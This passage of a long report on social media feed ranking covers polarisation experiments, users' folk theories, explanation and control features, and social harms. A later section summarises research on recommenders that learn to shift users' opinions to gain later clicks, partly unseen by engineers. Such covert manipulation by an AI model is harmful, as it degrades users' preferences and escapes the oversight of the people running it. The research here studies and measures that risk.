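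The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues supports the claim that seeing more or fewer of certain posts changes how people feel. It doesn't measure how many of those posts X's ranking adds, so its result is narrower than Scientific American suggested when it wrote that the study provides compelling evidence that "these algorithms cause polarization". In the study, political posts got more engagement than other posts, so a ranking based on engagement probably promotes them. But divisive posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones.

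A larger project tested several new rankings at once. The Center for Human-Compatible AI invited researchers to submit designs in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) and estimated that testing each one would cost about $50,000. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* the results for 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election.

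Three of the five designs came from the competition. One added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum, one replaced political posts with others that both Republicans and Democrats should find valuable, and one favoured posts that challenge stereotypes about the parties. The team chose the other two. The first ranked posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity higher, and the second also ranked posts containing insults or moral outrage lower.

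Together, the five designs reduced a measure of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Only the design that added news and the one that moved compassionate posts up and insults down had statistically significant effects on their own. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

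Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because their extension couldn't alter feeds on phones and gave writers no reason to post differently. That is plausible but untested. The result is also fairly fragile, because the team tested ten main outcomes. If none had really changed and they were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The result is more credible because the team committed to its analysis in advance and Piccardi and colleagues found something similar.

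Time spent changed in a less expected way, falling by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rising by 0.32 on X. If X's ranking had already maximised time on its website, a change designed for another purpose should not have increased it. So X either was not tuning its feed for time on its website or was not doing so very well. This experiment provides evidence about the ranking's objective, which outside experiments rarely do. The team says it doesn't know why the platforms differed.

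### Why the findings conflict

| Study | Platform and date | What the researchers changed | Feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked feed to newest-first | No detectable effect on polarisation |
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | Nothing; users rated tweets from both feeds | Worse just after reading ranked tweets |
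| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | Ranked feed to newest-first, and the reverse | No detectable effect on polarisation |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, summer 2024 | Fewer or more divisive posts | About 2 degrees warmer or colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five new rankings | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

These results are less contradictory than they look. A tweet can annoy someone for a minute without changing what she thinks of the other party three months later. A newest-first feed removes the ranking but can leave plenty of hostile posts, and in 2020 it increased the amount of political content. Piccardi and colleagues instead pushed the hostile posts themselves far down the feed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives this difference in method as the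 most likely reason its result doesn't match those of 2020.

A study's conclusion can depend on which outcomes the researchers measure. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking had a political effect because they asked about Trump, Ukraine and policy priorities as well as affective polarisation and party loyalty. If they had measured only the last two, they would have reported no political effect.

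### Why the findings expire

A correct finding can go out of date. Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues (2025), in *Visibility Allocation Systems*, note that recommendation systems change so often that it can be unclear which version a study evaluated and whether its conclusions still apply. For example, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, analysed more than five million Facebook posts by 40 news organisations to study how the company made news less visible. The 2020 findings about political content therefore describe a feed that Facebook has since changed considerably. Similarly, the transformer-based system whose code X published in 2026 is very different from the one Twitter described in 2023, shortly before Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

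A feed changes even if nobody edits the code, because it retrains on users' behaviour, and users change in response to the feed. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics*, simulated this loop with users whose opinions shift a little with each video and a recommender that learns from their reactions. Populations that started mostly neutral were more likely to become polarised, while already polarised ones did not become more so. A study of the same recommender could therefore find harm or no harm depending on when it began.

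Feedback can also make a feed's own effects look like users' preferences. Morini and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who reacted to posts at random. When the feed ranked posts by popularity, early reactions predicted almost perfectly which posts it would keep showing. An auditor who saw only the final counts might conclude that people preferred those posts, even though the simulated users had no preferences. Real users do have preferences, so the simulation shows only that popularity alone is weak evidence of them.

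### Effects without a mechanism

Researchers can establish an effect without knowing what produces it. A drug trial can show that a medicine works before anyone understands how, and doctors can rely on the result because next year's tablets will contain the same compound. A feed experiment can be just as rigorous, but next year's feed may rank posts differently. If researchers don't know which part of the ranking caused an effect, they can't tell whether an update has removed the effect without running the experiment again.

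Repeating experiments is expensive, and access is getting harder to obtain. Scientific American describes platforms' cooperation as increasingly rare, and Efstratiou and colleagues note that YouTube no longer offers the data connections that made many test-account studies possible.

Findings about people probably last longer than findings about a particular feed. If hostile posts make readers feel colder towards the other party, they will probably still do so after the next update. But researchers have to keep measuring how many hostile posts a feed supplies. A permanent panel of users who donated their feeds every month would let them do that without access to the model, and would show roughly when the feed had changed.

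## Do users understand their feeds, and do explanations and controls help?

Daily users have watched their feeds for longer than most auditors have, but each user sees only their own. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed 40 Facebook users every post from their networks, next to the posts that had appeared in their News Feeds. More than half had not known that software was choosing which posts they saw. Some had noticed that a friend never appeared and assumed the friend was leaving them out. The discovery upset people at first, especially when posts from close friends and family were missing. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied as before, but they used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it.

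A sample of forty people is too small to show how common this ignorance was, and people who know that a filter exists may still not understand how it works. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of American adults on Facebook said they didn't understand why some posts appeared in their feeds and others didn't. Awareness has probably grown since then. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) treats it as well known among users that platforms learn from likes, comments and views. Many users now have a theory about how their feed works, though it may be wrong.

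### Folk theories

A folk theory is a user's informal account of how a feed works. One user may believe that watching a video twice will bring more like it, while another may believe that the app hides posts by people like her.

People act on these theories. Sarah Cen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a music player they had built. Participants told that the software mainly tracked likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly tracked listening time. Nearly half said they also adapted their behaviour on real platforms, and some ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of them.

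Some users also try to change other people's feeds. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content for this reason. The share among all users could well be lower, because people who take online surveys for money may know more about such systems than most.

The theory about watching twice is probably at least roughly right. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists some of the inputs to the feed's predictions, including how many seconds a user has spent on status updates in the past 14 days and how often she has quickly scrolled past a particular friend's posts in the past week. So a user has good reason to think that hurrying past her cousin's posts will push them down her feed. She would be unlikely to guess that the inputs also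 include how far down her feed the first post with a link appears.

Users are more likely to make mistakes when they assume the software knows why they did something. If a man comments "stop showing me this" and the scoring formula gives every predicted comment the same weight, his complaint could bring him more posts of the same kind.

The theory that platforms suppress certain people's posts is harder to judge. Fedorova and colleagues show how a recommender could neglect a minority's tastes even if no one wrote a rule against them. Their model, like the one that predicted Cara's film rating, fills in a table of ratings from a few general patterns. Each pattern has a singular value, which measures how much of the table it accounts for, and the model drops any pattern whose singular value is below a certain limit.

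Suppose 100 readers each give five bestsellers a rating of 1, and ten other readers do the same for five niche books. All other ratings are 0. The singular value is √(100 × 5), or about 22.4, for the bestseller pattern and √(10 × 5), or about 7.1, for the niche pattern. If the software discards patterns with singular values below 10, it loses the niche pattern and has no basis for recommending niche books, even to the ten people who like them. Those readers might correctly notice that the recommender neglects their books but mistakenly think somebody ordered it to.

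The same model gives some support to campaigns that ask people to like posts by neglected authors. If enough mainstream readers raise their ratings of a niche book by the right amount, the software can learn that some people want it. A smaller increase has no effect, and a larger one makes the software classify the campaigners as niche readers. Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a website for readers. Recommendations for niche readers improved considerably, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But in the simulation 80% of mainstream readers took part, which no real campaign could expect. A campaign may also benefit the platform it is protesting against, because the extra likes count as engagement.

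Users can rarely test properly how their actions affect their feeds. Suppose a woman likes five gardening videos on Monday and sees more of them on Tuesday. Her likes may have caused the change, or everyone may be seeing more gardening videos because it is spring. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran bots on YouTube that could share one viewing history and then behave differently, but she can't compare her feed with that of an otherwise identical user who didn't like the videos.

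### What explanations disclose

Platforms could correct wrong theories by explaining their feeds. In 2019 Facebook added a menu item called "Why am I seeing this post?", which Sethuraman's *Why Am I Seeing This?* describes as the app's first built-in information about ranking. It shows users how they are connected to the post, for instance by following the page that published it. It also lists the factors that generally most influence the order of posts: how often they interact with the poster and with that type of post, and how popular the post is.

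This explains a single recommendation, but only partly. "You often comment on Maria's posts" may well apply to every post by Maria, including one the feed ranked fortieth. The user learns which kinds of input matter, but not why this post ranked above the next one.

Meta's system cards are longer explanations, each a public page about one recommender. Meta AI launched 22 of them for Facebook and Instagram in 2023. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that without information people would imagine "the worst fears and the worst suspicions" (Fortune, 2023).

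The card for the Facebook feed covers posts from the friends, pages and groups a user has chosen. It describes much the same steps as Meta's account of Explore, so it mainly helps readers understand the code and inputs, though it leaves out the weights. One input it lists, "An embedding to represent the viewer", is described accurately, but few readers could use the description.

The card is also vague about the objective. One passage describes the system as predicting what people will find most valuable, and another as choosing what they are most likely to engage with. These can differ, as when a user spends an hour arguing in the comments and later regrets it.

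Meta wrote in 2023 that its own research had found people want to explore the cards when the information is relevant to them. But every user gets the same card, a general description that contains nothing about their own feed.

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Behind the Feed*, went through the Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn apps on a phone and recorded 210 labels, explanations and settings that give users information about an algorithm's decisions or let them respond to those decisions.

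| What the item is about | Items found | Visible beside the post or ad | Offers a history, log or public record to check | Offers a way to contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and recommendations | 114 | 10 (9%) | 8 (7%) | 2 (2%) |
| Advertising | 67 | 24 (36%) | 17 (25%) | 0 |
| Moderation and other enforcement | 29 | 4 (14%) | 4 (14%) | 9 (31%) |

Users get the least help with the decisions they encounter most often. Guo and Wei found that an explanation in a menu typically took two taps to reach, a settings page four, and a policy page five. They did not judge whether the explanations accurately described what the ranking models computed. They treat their counts as a snapshot because apps differ between users and change often.

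There is less evidence about what explanations do for the people who read them. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 people who used Facebook for at least two hours a day. They mostly wanted an explanation when something unfamiliar appeared, and they wanted it short and free of technical terms. They also wanted to know how Facebook was using their personal data. Most thought explanations would improve their experience, but they were imagining explanations they had never had. The interviews probably took place around 2022, judging by the web pages the paper cites. Researchers could test whether an explanation teaches people anything by asking them, before and after they read it, to predict which of two posts their feed will put first.

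Explanations may also fail to persuade people who understand them. Fortune mentions an argument from The Verge that users may know how the feed works and simply be uncomfortable with it. According to Cameron and colleagues, a leaked Facebook document titled "Demotions Transparency Does Not A Priori Increase Legitimacy" explains why openness about demotions doesn't necessarily help users see them as justified. They don't mention an experiment, so the document may be one employee's argument rather than a finding.

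The argument is still plausible. Suppose a woman suspects that Facebook has halved the score of her post about a vaccine, and Facebook confirms it. If she believes the post was accurate, she now has a definite grievance. She might accept the decision if Facebook went beyond disclosure and let her see the evidence and appeal. Even X's new tool for checking labels, which goes further than most, didn't show one user which two of his posts X had marked as possible spam.

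### Buttons that do less than people expect

When Facebook was developing "Why am I seeing this post?", people told the company that an explanation wasn't enough unless they could also change something. Most feeds already had some controls by then. It is easier to test whether these controls work than whether an explanation does.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the best-known test in 2022. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop recommending" button on YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned each person to a group. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of the site's own forms of feedback, and in the control group it sent nothing. The researchers then compared how often, across the groups, YouTube recommended videos similar to those people had already rejected.

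| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |

So if someone in the control group would have seen 100 more videos of the kind she had rejected, pressing "Not interested" would still have left her with 89. YouTube replied that its controls don't block whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That may be a fair defence of the design, but people who press the button to get rid of a topic have misunderstood what it does, and the label "Not interested" doesn't make that clear to them.

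The button with the most definite instruction, to stop recommending a channel, was the most effective. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, when a user selects "Not Interested" on a post, the software will now stop showing posts from that author but will only "attempt to demote similar content". On Facebook, "Show more" and "Show less" change the scores of similar posts only temporarily, and the system card doesn't specify for how long.

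### Telling the feed in words

Meta's newer controls let people adjust their recommendations in ordinary language. Instagram began testing one called Your Algorithm on its short videos in October 2025, then extended it to Explore in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, as Social Media Today reported. It shows a user the topics the software has inferred she likes, and she can add or remove topics.

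Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the idea in a post that Civic Tech Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. He concedes that "no human can read a neural net" and explain why it predicted someone would like a video. A large language model can now give a name, such as "men's fashion", to a cluster of posts with similar embeddings. Mosseri argues that people can't have agency over a system without an interface they understand, and that the names provide one.

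The list gives users a new view of the learned model. But a second model writes the description, and the names that language models gave to units in smaller recommenders often failed when researchers tested them. A user might see "men's fashion" on her list when the ranking model has actually learned that she watches anything with a certain actor. If she removed the topic, she would lose some videos she wanted to keep and still see some she was tired of.

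The choice of topics also limits what she can ask for. She can't use the control to get more posts from accounts she follows, as Bell notes in the headline of *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026). Many users apparently want those posts. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reports continuing demand for a chronological feed of people they follow. Mosseri wrote that Instagram was working on allowing requests about people, moods and types of post.

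Threads, Meta's rival to X, has a more public version. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a user asks for more or less of something in a post beginning "Dear Algo", and the feed changes for three days. Anyone who reposts the request gets the same change. Meta at least tells users how long the change lasts, which is unusual. Guo and Wei found that 86% of the items that let people act did not explain what the action would change or for how long.

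On 13 October 2026 Facebook added a chatbot prompt to its own version of Your Algorithm. Hutchinson reports that it works in the main feed and in short videos (*Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). The company says recommendations will respond immediately. When someone taps "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they disliked.

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, the news recommender researcher Christoph Trattner (2026) writes that Meta combines these instructions with the signals it already uses, and asks what happens when a person's later behaviour conflicts with what she asked for. Suppose, as an invented example, that "less football" halves the score of every football clip. A clip that would have scored 0.40 now scores 0.20, and ranks below a recipe that scores 0.30. During the World Cup she watches highlights of several matches, and the model's predictions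 for football double. The clip's score is now 0.80, halved to 0.40, so it ranks above the recipe again. Her instruction is still in force, but she would reasonably think that Facebook had ignored it.

Trattner proposes that platforms keep an explicit pause or removal in force for a stated time unless the user changes it, but allow a softer "show less" to adapt. He suggests testing whether excluded topics come back early, and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Mozilla's method, which gives a control group a button that does nothing, would suit the second test well. Trattner wrote a month after the Facebook launch and described such tests as the next step, so for now the main evidence that the new controls work is Meta's own account.

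### Asking people at the right moment

Even a working control is of little use if nobody opens it. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, cite earlier research in which people rarely found such settings, or set them once and forgot them. They also doubt that people know in advance what they want to see, since someone may realise she is tired of video game clips only after the sixth one.

Their browser extension, Compass, works inside YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short videos. If a user asks for more "scientific fun facts", Compass drafts a description of what this includes. When it is unsure whether a video matches, such as one about human culture, it asks whether she wants more like it and broadens the description if she says yes. It also suggests new preferences, for example after she dislikes a clip that follows several similar ones. *Chat with the 'For You' Algorithm* describes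 a related prototype with TikTok videos, in which a chatbot offers to revise the recommendations after three skips in a row.

Compass then changes the feed in two ways. It adds and removes videos on the page, and it simulates the user's behaviour so that YouTube's recommender adjusts to what she asked for. People who rewatch videos to train a feed are using the second method manually.

Barua and colleagues tested Compass on 15 people for ten days. Some had the full version, and the rest had one in which they had to set preferences and start the adjustment themselves.

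| | Full Compass | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Times each person refined a preference, on average | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

An average of 0.14 is consistent with one refinement among seven people. Both groups could change their feeds, so the difference mostly shows how much prompting matters. The group was tiny and the trial was short, and people might start to ignore the prompts after a few months. Still, a gap this large suggests that unchanged settings give platforms little information about what users want.

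### A feed with its workings on show

MySky takes the opposite approach and shows users the whole ranking process. It runs on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, who also led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University introduced it in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026). According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, the feed's settings panel shows every stage of the ranking exactly as it runs.

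*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes the choices available in MySky. It can include posts from accounts the user follows, posts those accounts liked, posts by authors or on topics the user has engaged with before, and popular posts from elsewhere. It then ranks them partly by whether they seem constructive. An angry post can count as constructive if it helps people deal with a disagreement.

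This shows users the objective, the inputs and the order of the steps, which no big platform does in its app. Whether a post is constructive is still a prediction, and users can see how much that prediction counts but not why one angry post passed and another failed. They can also turn it down and see how their feed changes, which gives them a better way to test a folk theory than most people have.

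Stray (2026) reports in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that the project had more than 60,000 daily users by late August. These users chose an experimental feed on a network that already attracts people with opinions about feeds. Barua and colleagues note that only a small fraction of users ever build a custom feed on platforms that offer them. MySky users don't have to build their own, but the project can't show whether the average Facebook user would look at the panel.

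### Driving without knowing the engine

Users may not need to understand how recommendation algorithms work. Most people can control a car without knowing how its engine works. Mosseri similarly wants people to understand the interface rather than the neural network. The comparison is a good argument that users don't have to read the code to have a say, and a "Not interested" button that worked would help them more than reading it.

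A driver understands her car's controls. When she turns the wheel left, the car goes left, at once and every time, and she notices if it doesn't. A user who asks her feed for less football may not know how long the request lasts, and she can't see the clips that it removed. Unlike a steering wheel, the feed also adjusts to her past behaviour, so an hour of tired scrolling can undo what she asked for in the morning.

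Topic controls let a user see more recipes and less football, but the software still ranks the recipe posts by how she is likely to respond to them. She also can't use these controls to say that she wants to spend less time on the app. On Facebook, she can at least open the "Following" tab, which shows posts from accounts she follows, newest first.

Drivers also depend on people who understand engines, such as mechanics who can find out why the brakes are soft and inspectors who can take a car off the road. The engineers behind a feed can explain only part of what it has learned, and users have no easy way to reach them. A user who thinks an instruction to her feed had no effect probably has nowhere to complain, because only two of the 114 ranking items that Guo and Wei found offered any way to contest a decision.

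## Which social consequences can be traced to the opacity of feeds?

Some Facebook users in Motahhare Eslami's 2015 study blamed their friends when the software hid posts from them. Learning about the ranking corrected this mistake. Other harms don't depend on such ignorance. For example, Mark Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend a change that reduced the spread of false posts, although his staff had told him it would help.

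To blame a harm on opacity, someone has to show that the harm would shrink if the right people understood the feed. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Arvind Narayanan traces most of the familiar harms to engagement optimisation itself, and writes that they would continue even if companies were more open about their algorithms, spent more on moderation and gave users more control. There may be exceptions, and the most alarming is influence that nobody intended.

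### Making people easier to predict

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues, as reported in the New Statesman, that feed algorithms rewarded for clicks learned to change the user's mind "by making the user more predictable". He says their designers expected them to show people more of what they already liked. If people with extreme preferences click more reliably, an algorithm can get more clicks by making people more extreme.

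Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulation of this kind, and two steps are enough to show the idea. One of their simulated users starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Suppose a right-wing post annoys her so much that her chance of clicking on the next left-wing post rises to 75%. (A single post would hardly do this to a real person, and in the simulation the change is gradual.)

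| First post | Second post | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | Left-wing | 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 |
| Right-wing | Left-wing | 0.10 + 0.75 = 0.85 |

A recommender that maximises the chance of a click on the next post will show the user the left-wing post first, while one that maximises total clicks will start with the right-wing post. She probably won't click on the right-wing post, but the recommender shows it because seeing it makes her more likely to click later.

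Engineers can set how much later clicks count by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Here, starting with the right-wing post is better if 0.10 + 0.75γ is more than 0.40 + 0.40γ, which is true when γ is above about 0.86. If the effect were weaker, and the right-wing post permanently raised her chance of clicking on left-wing posts to only 42%, the recommender would need more than 15 further left-wing posts to recover the clicks it lost by starting with the right-wing post.

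With enough users, the software can find the better sequence by trial and error, without anyone programming it to annoy a user.

### Formal versions of the argument

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the general problem "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better, but also by changing their interests or driving away those who are hard to predict.

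Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the software behaves as though the incentive didn't exist. Training a recommender only on its immediate results can hide an incentive to change users' interests, but a second procedure that works over a longer period can bring it back. In a simulated news feed, the researchers trained 20 simple recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. Users' interests changed faster and further than under ordinary training, although each recommender was still learning only to predict the next click.

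A company's A/B tests have a similar structure, since the company keeps whichever version did better over several weeks. The AI agents that tune YouTube's reward using live results also work this way. This selection is slow and noisy, and may be too weak to favour a model because of how it changes people. But training a model only on the next click doesn't by itself rule out that effect.

Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering in terms of cause and effect. Tampering is "learnable" if a recommender can raise its later reward by changing a user's opinions. A recommender "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations couldn't change opinions.

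The simulated recommender used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, to choose 30 posts in a row from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying their politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which made the users more partisan, and in the second half it showed mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, the kind of posts they already liked.

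A much cruder method earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticking to the one with the most clicks per post. Tampering therefore wasn't necessary for a good score, but Q-learning led to it every time the researchers retrained the system.

Russell also co-authored *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which measures how far a recommender shifts users' preferences. The study simulated users who choose less randomly when they have certain preferences, so a recommender can gain by moving them towards those preferences. It valued the items users chose both by their preferences at the time and by their initial preferences.

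| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing people | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but with items that were worth nothing to users by their original standards. The penalty, which took account of users' original preferences and of how those preferences would have developed if users had seen random items, largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, and left the recommender with less engagement than the short-sighted one. A company that judges changes by engagement would be unlikely to accept that loss.

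### Do real feeds do this?

The simulations show that standard training methods can find such strategies if people react in certain ways. The researchers made different assumptions about how people react. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a right-wing post makes a left-wing user more attached to left-wing posts. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, seeing a topic at the top of the feed always makes people more interested in it. In Davidson and Ye's model, recommending videos partly because they are going viral can make a population less polarised.

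Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of unwanted influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". The 2023 experiment on X found that switching to the ranked feed changed some political views, but it doesn't show that the change in views increased engagement. Evidence for Russell's claim would have to show a feed making recommendations that get fewer clicks now but change people so that they click more later.

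The claim that feeds have already learned to do this also faces a strong objection. The ranking models that Meta and X have described mostly predict what a person will do with the post in front of her. Training of this kind doesn't reward a model for next week's clicks, so it doesn't teach the model to give up a click today to gain more later.

But a recommender can influence people without having an incentive to. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction as the long-term one, only less far. Training a program only on immediate reward can also fail to stop it from favouring later reward. In a deliberately simple test by Krueger and colleagues, a program trained this way learned to favour later reward in three of five runs. Its successive choices tended to match, so it credited its current choice with a benefit that the previous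 one had produced.

Reinforcement learning for long-term value weakens the objection, because it rewards the software for later results. Carroll and colleagues call it a growing trend and name YouTube and Meta among the companies leading the work. How much it weakens the objection depends on how far into the future the reward extends. Kuaishou trains OneRec with reinforcement learning, but the reward is a preference score for videos the model has just generated. Pinterest's researchers look for actions on a single day that tend to precede regular use, so a model that predicts only today's actions could still advance a goal that is weeks away.

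If a feed learned to tamper with its users, its engineers might well not notice. Kasirzadeh and Evans could see the strategy because they plotted how often the recommender chose each of three labelled sources. A real feed chooses among billions of items, and the extra clicks would count as a success in an A/B test. Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017), in *Unknowable Manipulators*, warned that software could develop such strategies without the company intending it. They compare the subtlest ones to a bar owner handing out free salty snacks, which lead customers to buy more drinks without realising why.

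Unintended influence is therefore the harm that would depend most directly on opacity, because a company that saw it happening would at least have to decide whether to allow it. It also has the least evidence from real feeds.

### Creators and the next hit

There is better evidence that people who post for a living can't predict who will see their work. Narayanan cites a study of short videos in which an account's most popular video had, on average, 64 times as many views as its median video on TikTok, and 40 times as many on YouTube. Another study tried to predict how often people would retweet a tweet. Its best model explained no more than half of the variation, and knowing what the tweet said hardly improved the predictions.

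Narayanan writes that creators respond by posting more, even if quality suffers. Posting more raises their chance of a hit. If each video has a 2% chance of becoming one, someone who posts 10 videos a month has an 18% chance of at least one hit, and someone who posts 50 has a 64% chance. The second creator has a steadier income but a fifth of the time to spend on each video. Narayanan doesn't measure how many creators make this choice. He also points out that the same chance of going viral has given many musicians and entertainers a start.

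Because feeds are opaque, a creator whose views halve can't tell whether she has been unlucky, the platform has demoted her or the ranking has changed. She should probably carry on in the first case, appeal in the second and try something different in the third. Reach varies so much that a real demotion is easy to miss, and some people who have only been unlucky conclude that the platform is suppressing them. Publishing the algorithm wouldn't remove most of the uncertainty about reach, because in Narayanan's simulations a post's reach was unpredictable even under a known rule.

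Other publishers have understood the feed well enough to exploit it. Divisive posts drew comments, and a former social media producer for Fox News, whom Narayanan quotes, said, "We would intentionally post content that would be divisive." The Polish party that increased its share of negative posts had also worked out what Facebook's ranking favoured. Both could learn this from how their own posts performed, without seeing the ranking's weights. A clearer account of the ranking could have made the harm worse in these cases.

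### Standards that nobody chose to override

Narayanan also argues that feeds weaken institutions such as journalism, science, public health and art, because ranking by engagement takes no account of each institution's own idea of quality or its ways of judging it, such as peer review. He imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a medical expert's reminder to get a flu vaccination because the speaker, a woman, doesn't fit the stereotype of a medical expert. The user then lingers on an angry video and later regrets it. Journals still choose which papers to publish, but social media affects which of them scientists hear about.

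These companies ranked every kind of post in the same way, which Narayanan thinks makes sense only for entertainment. They therefore ranked medical advice by comments rather than by medical training, though probably nobody there decided that comments were the better guide.

He says many people have observed the damage to news, but the claim that it extends to every other institution is his own. He and his co-authors counted more than 2.5 million political videos on TikTok in the 45 days before the 2020 US election. The count shows that politics was moving onto a platform known for dancing, but not that political argument got worse. Newspapers also chased readers long before feeds existed.

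Opacity plays only a small part in the conflict between a newspaper's standards and its reach, since a newspaper that knew every weight in the ranking algorithm would still have to choose between them. But people find it hard to object to an unstated policy. If Facebook had announced in 2018 that it would rank health advice partly by how many comments and reshares it was likely to get, doctors could have asked for a justification.

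### What a feed tells people about themselves

People also draw conclusions about themselves from what a feed shows them. Brown argues that feeds affect authenticity, which he divides into understanding oneself and acting on desires one endorses on reflection.

Feeds threaten the first because they rely on behaviour, and lingering on a video doesn't show that someone wants more like it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers compared the stated values of 715 X users with the posts in their feeds. They found that X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values, which supports part of this argument. It doesn't prove that the users regretted seeing the posts, since they may have wanted to know what their opponents think.

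Explaining the feed to users wouldn't solve this problem, but a different ranking might. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which users set weights on values they cared about. The resulting feeds differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

Self-understanding depends on knowing why posts appear. Brown gives the invented example of Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim. Her feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like one, and tries to change this by seeing less of her conservative relatives. But the posts appear mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live, so she may not have the trait she is trying to get rid of.

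Telling Farah that "users like you" engaged with these posts would not help, because she needs to know how they are like her. Rerunning the model with a different location could give her a partial answer.

Users don't always need to know why something was recommended to them. Brown also describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending things with lesbian or bisexual themes. The recommendations raised a question about her sexuality that she could answer for herself, whatever had caused them. Brown worries that users with complete control of their feeds might never come across such surprises.

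### Do companies owe people reasons?

A person might object to an unexplained feed even if it never misled her. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that power over people is legitimate only if members of the community can tell that it is being used properly, which they can't do if the powerful are unable to explain their decisions. Brown cites Lazar among the writers who regard control over what people see as a new kind of social power.

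The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation because people need to know an institution's rules to look after their own interests. Someone who knows why a bank refused her a loan can improve her next application or challenge a mistake. Brown points out that Vredenburgh's article doesn't discuss social media feeds, where a single recommendation usually matters far less than a loan. Vredenburgh's argument seems to extend most easily to creators, who can lose income under rules they can't see.

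A company could reply that users are free to leave and that newspapers don't explain every choice of headline. That is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to know why she saw one video, but it is less convincing when a creator's whole audience is on one platform.

Lazar's argument also doesn't obviously require a company to explain every prediction. Facebook could have said why it gave a reshare 30 points and what its tests had found, even if nobody could explain a predicted probability of 0.03. The argument is harder to apply when engineers left a question to the data. The company can defend that decision, but it has no reasons to give for the particular standard that the model learned.

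### When disclosure misleads

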